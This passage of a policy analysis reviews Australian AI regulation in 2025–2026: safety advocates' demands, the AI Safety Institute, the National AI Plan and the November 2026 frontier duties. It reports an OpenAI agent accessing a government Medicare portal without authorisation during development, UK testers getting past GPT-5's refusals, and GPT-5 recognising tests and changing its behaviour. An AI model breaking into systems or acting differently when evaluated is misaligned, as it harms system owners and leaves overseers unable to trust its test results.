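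Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government and that an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). The government said that the agent had not accessed any personal information. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the data as "not particularly sensitive" but called the incident a warning about technology developed "without guardrails in place". The breach was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the Australian government's systems. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

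#### Which laws could apply

Section 478.1 of the Criminal Code seems the closest fit, because the agent obtained data that was not public. But Marles said nobody had asked the agent to do so, which makes intent hard to prove. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reported support for a prosecution.

Legal experts in the United States were more doubtful about similar cases there. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that some thought criminal investigations would face an extremely high burden, because the models had acted autonomously and there was no evidence that anyone had designed them to break into other networks. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, thought accountability would depend on what the companies knew, and compared the situation to owning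 a tiger and leaving its cage unlocked. That comparison fits a claim of negligence or recklessness better than an offence that requires intent.

Privacy law offers little help here. The statutory claim for serious invasions of privacy requires that someone's privacy was invaded, and the agent had accessed only aggregate figures and other non-personal data. The Privacy Act's duty to secure personal information falls on the organisation that holds it, which in this case would have been Services Australia.

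OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report the breach. The Privacy Act requires notification of an "eligible data breach", which must involve personal information and be likely to cause serious harm. None of the other laws that Sparke Helmore discusses would require a company to report a break-in by its own model. Albanese criticised the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice, but ABC News did not report him accusing the company of breaking a reporting rule. The delay mattered because the weakness was still there for others to find during the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email.

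#### What each side can draw from it

The breach closely resembles the unauthorised agent action that Good Ancestors described in August 2025. It also supports the supply chain argument. No Australian business had deployed the agent and no Australian had used it, so rules for deployers would not have bound anyone, and a sector regulator would have had no product to examine. Australian agencies did not detect the break-in. The government found out only because OpenAI looked through its records and chose to tell the government.

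The Commission's supporters can reply that breaking into a computer is already illegal, and that the two gaps the case exposed, over intent and reporting, can be closed without AI-specific law. For example, Parliament could require anyone whose software has entered another organisation's system to tell the owner promptly. Much of the failure was also not specific to AI. Marles said the data "was not sitting behind a particularly high fence", so a human hacker might have got in too, and better security and a closely watched inbox would have helped. The known harm was far below the Stress Test's threshold for moderate harm, so the breach does not confirm the experts' forecast.

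The guardrails that the government proposed in 2024 might not have prevented the breach either. A system would have needed certification before it went on the market, but OpenAI was still training and evaluating this agent. Through the duty to disclose large training runs, the government might have learned that the model existed, but not what it had done. To prevent a similar breach, a law would have to cover how companies contain and monitor their models during development, including development overseas.

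## What the critics asked for and what the government adopted

Australian AI safety groups were already campaigning for a national safety institute and an AI Act when the interim report came out. By early December 2026, Australia had the institute, and the government had promised binding duties for frontier developers but had not introduced a bill.

### The AI Safety Institute

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Australia and other participants committed to "create or expand AI safety institutes". Ten months later Australia still had none, and Australians for AI Safety organised an open letter about the lack of an institute before the 2025 federal election. According to EIN Presswire's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025), Australia was the only signatory that had not yet acted. The philosopher Toby Ord, who backed the campaign, warned that Australia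 could have "little say on the AI systems that will increasingly affect its future". In May 2025 the campaign sent a letter with hundreds of signatures to Tim Ayres on his first day as industry minister.

Good Ancestors had put a longer case to Treasury in January. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) proposed spending $8–50 million a year on the institute, presenting it largely as an economic measure that would ease public concern about AI and so speed up adoption. The charity also argued that the government needed its own technical staff to oversee advanced AI, and that an institute would help Australia win part of a global market for AI testing and assurance, which the charity expected to reach $276 billion by 2030. It is doubtful that an institute would help Australia win part of that market, since a public testing body does not by itself give local firms anything to export.

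The submission put the cost at 0.001–0.1% of the yearly benefits of faster AI adoption. It gave a range of $45 billion to $600 billion for what AI adoption could add each year by 2030, and the percentages seem to come from dividing $50 million by the low figure and $8 million by the high one. If so, they compare the cost with everything AI might add, most of which could come without an institute. The proposal was cheap, but the percentages are little help in judging its return.

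Three days after the interim report, Good Ancestors cited the release of GPT-5, OpenAI's new flagship model, as an example of what Australia could not check for itself. EIN Presswire's *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia’s AI Safety Deficit* (2025) notes that OpenAI thought the model might help novices create known biological or chemical threats. The United Kingdom's institute had found several ways around the model's refusals. One got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI was fixing it.

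That is good evidence for having such an institute somewhere, but weaker evidence for a second one, because a fix to the model protects Australian users too. An Australian institute could still do work that a British one has no reason to do, such as advising Australian regulators or studying risks to Australian government systems.

The GPT-5 case also showed a limit on any institute's work. Outside researchers found that the model could recognise a test and change its behaviour, which makes a good test result weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland compared this to a job interview, where a polished answer doesn't tell you what the candidate will do on the job.

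The government announced the institute on 25 November 2025. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said it would help identify future risks so the government could respond, according to The Queenslander's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of the National AI Plan, assigns the institute to monitor and test emerging AI capabilities, share what it learns, and give ministers and regulators independent advice.

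The institute in the government's plan is close to what Gradient Institute had requested two months earlier, a scientific body that would come before broad regulation. But Gradient had also wanted powers to intervene quickly, and the plan described an advisory body. The Medicare portal breach showed how much that difference matters. The government's institute was operating by the time OpenAI reported the breach, but it was not among the first to be told.

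### Different versions of binding duties

The demand for an AI Act had support in parliament before the Commission began its inquiry. A Senate committee, in Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), recommended "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" for high-risk uses of AI, in line with the third of the department's legal options. It also wanted the law to list general-purpose models as high-risk.

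In August 2025, Good Ancestors asked for an Australian AI Act that "places mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI systems", which seems similar to the department's plan. Yet in 2024 it had warned against applying one set of guardrails to every model and company. The two positions are compatible if the Act puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers, who would have to assess risks and put safeguards in place before release. Good Ancestors had singled out one proposed guardrail, the duty to identify and manage foreseeable risks, as one that could make a real difference at leading laboratories.

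The charity also wanted Australia to be "courageous" and write domestic rules that would shape global behaviour, which is nearly the opposite of the Commission's advice that Australia should be a regulation taker. The better approach depends partly on the kind of rule. If a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy Australia, people everywhere benefit, and the developer does not have to repeat the test for each country. But if larger economies already require the same test, an Australian requirement adds little. If Australia demands much more than they do, a developer may not offer the model there.

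The critics agreed that the Commission had underestimated advanced AI, but they did not agree on an alternative. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney differed from Good Ancestors mainly on the form of the law, preferring framework legislation. Gradient put scientific capacity first, so a minister could have met its most urgent request without changing the law, by funding a research body. That would have given Good Ancestors only half of what it wanted.

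### Trust and productivity

The advocates argued that the guardrails would raise productivity, a claim that bore directly on the Commission's inquiry into growth. They said Australians are slow to adopt AI because they do not trust it, and that safety rules would give them a reason to trust it.

Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) cited a KPMG study in which only a third of Australians trusted AI, 78% wanted stronger regulation, and half had experienced or witnessed harm from AI. The campaign's election letter cited a 2024 survey in which nine in ten supported a new government regulator for AI. Good Ancestors used a Tech Council estimate that the annual value of AI in 2030 could be 156% higher with fast adoption than with slow adoption (for example, about $115 billion rather than $45 billion).

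These figures show that many Australians distrust AI and want it regulated, but not that regulation would make people trust it. Someone who tells a pollster that AI needs stronger rules may still distrust it once the rules exist, or may take the rules as confirmation that it is dangerous. Using AI regularly may also lead people to trust it, rather than trust leading them to use it. The Tech Council's figure is the gap between two speeds of adoption, and it doesn't show how much of that gap comes from distrust rather than cost, skills or a lack of useful products.

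Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports more recent figures from the payroll company ADP, which found that 44% of Australian workers use AI several times a week, but only 13% expect it to have a positive effect on their job responsibilities in the coming year. This is another problem for the advocates' argument, though it doesn't refute it, because pessimism about one's job is not the same as distrust of the technology. The figures suggest that people often use AI without much enthusiasm for it. Some may have little choice, since a parliamentary committee heard that staff often feel management has imposed AI on them.

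The election letter compared AI with aviation, which has both strict safety rules and wide public confidence. But passengers have also seen decades of safe flights. If rules build trust mainly by preventing accidents, that trust may take years to develop and will depend on whether the rules work.

The Commission's own estimate gives an idea of the size of the stakes. It assumed that AI would pay for itself in 70% of the tasks exposed to it, which led to about A$116 billion in extra annual output. The calculation covers whether AI is worth the cost, but not whether people are willing to use it. Suppose distrust kept AI out of some of those tasks, so that the share fell to 60%. With the Commission's other assumptions unchanged, the gain in multifactor productivity becomes:

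0.2 × 0.6 × 0.164 ≈ 0.020, or 2.0%

Extra output would then be about A$99 billion, or A$17 billion a year less. Rules that removed that distrust would be worth a lot, but rules that made AI too expensive for the same number of tasks would reduce output by just as much. Neither the Commission nor its critics measured which effect is larger. Measuring this would require comparing adoption before and after a similar law took effect, preferably against a place that did not pass one.

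Both effects are probably smaller for duties that fall only on frontier developers. Few companies would bear the cost directly. The public might not notice much, because the harms that half of Australians report having seen are presumably everyday ones, which testing for biological weapons would not address. Still, respondents to the 2024 survey named preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes as their top priority, so such rules might reassure some people. The harm these rules could prevent is a much stronger reason for them than the growth they might bring.

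### From the National AI Plan to the Australian Standards

In December 2025, about a week after announcing the institute, the government published its National AI Plan, which dropped the guardrails. The plan relied instead on existing laws and regulators, with the institute advising them. The advocates got one of their two main requests, the institute, but not the guardrails, at least for the time being. The outcome was close to what the Commission had recommended in August, although the timing alone does not show how much its advice influenced the government.

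The government took until 1 April 2026 to table its reply to the Senate committee that had recommended dedicated legislation in November 2024. In the reply, the Australian Government (2026) compared AI with electricity, another general-purpose technology. Electricity has its own safety laws and regulators, so the comparison doesn't really favour either side.

The government changed course in July 2026, when the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests* announced legally enforceable Australian Standards for AI, with legislation expected early in 2027. It also announced an Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department to implement the standards. In its *Australian AI Update*, the law firm White & Case thought the government had concluded that AI "requires purpose-built regulation". Another firm, Lander & Rogers, observed that regulation had returned in a more targeted form than the 2024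 guardrails.

The July package had little to do with the advocates' main concerns. Operators of large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay their full share of grid connection costs and use water efficiently. Artists would keep control over the use of their work in AI training. The government promised separate priorities for consumer safety, which the Attorney-General's Department said included a "Digital Duty of Care" requiring AI companies to build in safety by design, along with work on privacy, workplaces and consumer law. A duty of care could eventually cover some serious harms, but the announcement set no specific tests for frontier models.

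Albanese promised AI-specific legislation in July, two months before OpenAI told the government about the Medicare portal breach, so the breach cannot explain why the government returned to AI-specific law. It is a much better explanation for why the government included frontier developers.

In August parliament set up a bipartisan committee on AI, which sent Albanese its early advice on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

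That condition addresses the worry that Australia is too small to influence developers, because a company that wants Australian land and electricity for its data centres has a reason to accept terms it might otherwise avoid. The condition would give Australia no leverage over a company that trains all its models elsewhere.

### The November 2026 announcement

On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced mandatory safety and security duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia, and a new regulator to enforce them. The government defines these companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, lists six duties. Companies would have to:

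- keep their models secure, both while building them and after release
- look for serious risks and deal with them
- let independent evaluators assess their models
- tell the government quickly about any significant incident
- make their safety and security frameworks public
- change their practices when standards change.

White explains in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the regulator could impose penalties and would work with the AI Safety Institute. The institute would thus keep its technical role, and the regulator could act on its findings.

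The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned in September after the breach. Some of these commit it only to considering a measure. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the review recommends that the government consider making companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intended, and consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. Albanese separately promised mandatory reporting of incidents, but the criminal penalties remain a possibility.

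Another possible change would address the difficulty of proving intent when an AI agent breaks into a system on its own. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) mentions criminal-law changes for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct. Depending on the wording, prosecutors might then need to prove only that the company had not taken proper precautions, not that anyone intended the break-in.

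#### How it compares with the demands

The November duties are much closer to what Good Ancestors wanted than the 2024 guardrails were. The duties apply to companies that build frontier models and leave businesses that only use AI under existing law. They also cover development, the stage when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. The government followed part of the Commission's approach by acting on a problem that had occurred and keeping the new rules narrow, but it did not wait for a full set of gap analyses.

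The measures still should not be credited to the advocates. White and Mills both attribute the government's decision to the breach. The advocates had asked for similar duties for well over a year, during which the government first dropped the guardrails and then turned to data centres and copyright. Their requests may have made the idea more familiar to ministers, but the similarity is not evidence that they led to the measures.

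Several details will determine how much protection the law gives. Good Ancestors wanted safeguards before release, but the government announced a duty to submit to independent evaluation without specifying when the evaluation must happen or whether a bad result would stop a release. An evaluation after release would come too late for an open-weight model. The government has also not settled what counts as a frontier company. If it sets the threshold by how advanced a model is today, it will need to keep revising it as cheaper models catch up.

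The phrase "operating in Australia" raises a similar problem. OpenAI has customers in Australia and is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney, so a regulator could probably enforce rules against it. A foreign developer that publishes a model's weights online but has no office or contracts in Australia might not count as operating there.

#### Reactions and progress

Ministers defended the measures partly on the grounds of public trust. Albanese said that "social licence", meaning public acceptance, was "absolutely critical" to gaining AI's benefits, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government also expected the framework to attract investment. A year earlier, the Commission had thought that stating a preference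 for existing law would reassure investors more.

The Australian Council of Trade Unions backed both the duties and the regulator in *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*. OpenAI had accepted part of the plan in advance. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary committee in October that the company would support mandatory reporting of incidents like the Medicare breach. OpenAI gave up little by supporting this duty because it had already promised to report incidents, and Kwon's statement did not cover independent evaluation or penalties.

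The committee's final report, published in late November, discussed the proposed safety regulator and made more than 40 recommendations, including a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI. Technology executives interviewed for Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* called the recommendations a solid start if the government acted on them.

The text of Mills's article makes clear that there was no bill yet, although the headline says Australia "legislates" the six duties. The government expects to legislate in early 2027 but has not set a date for introducing the bill. Until parliament passes it, a frontier developer has no more legal obligation to submit a model for independent evaluation in Australia than it had when the Commission published its interim report.
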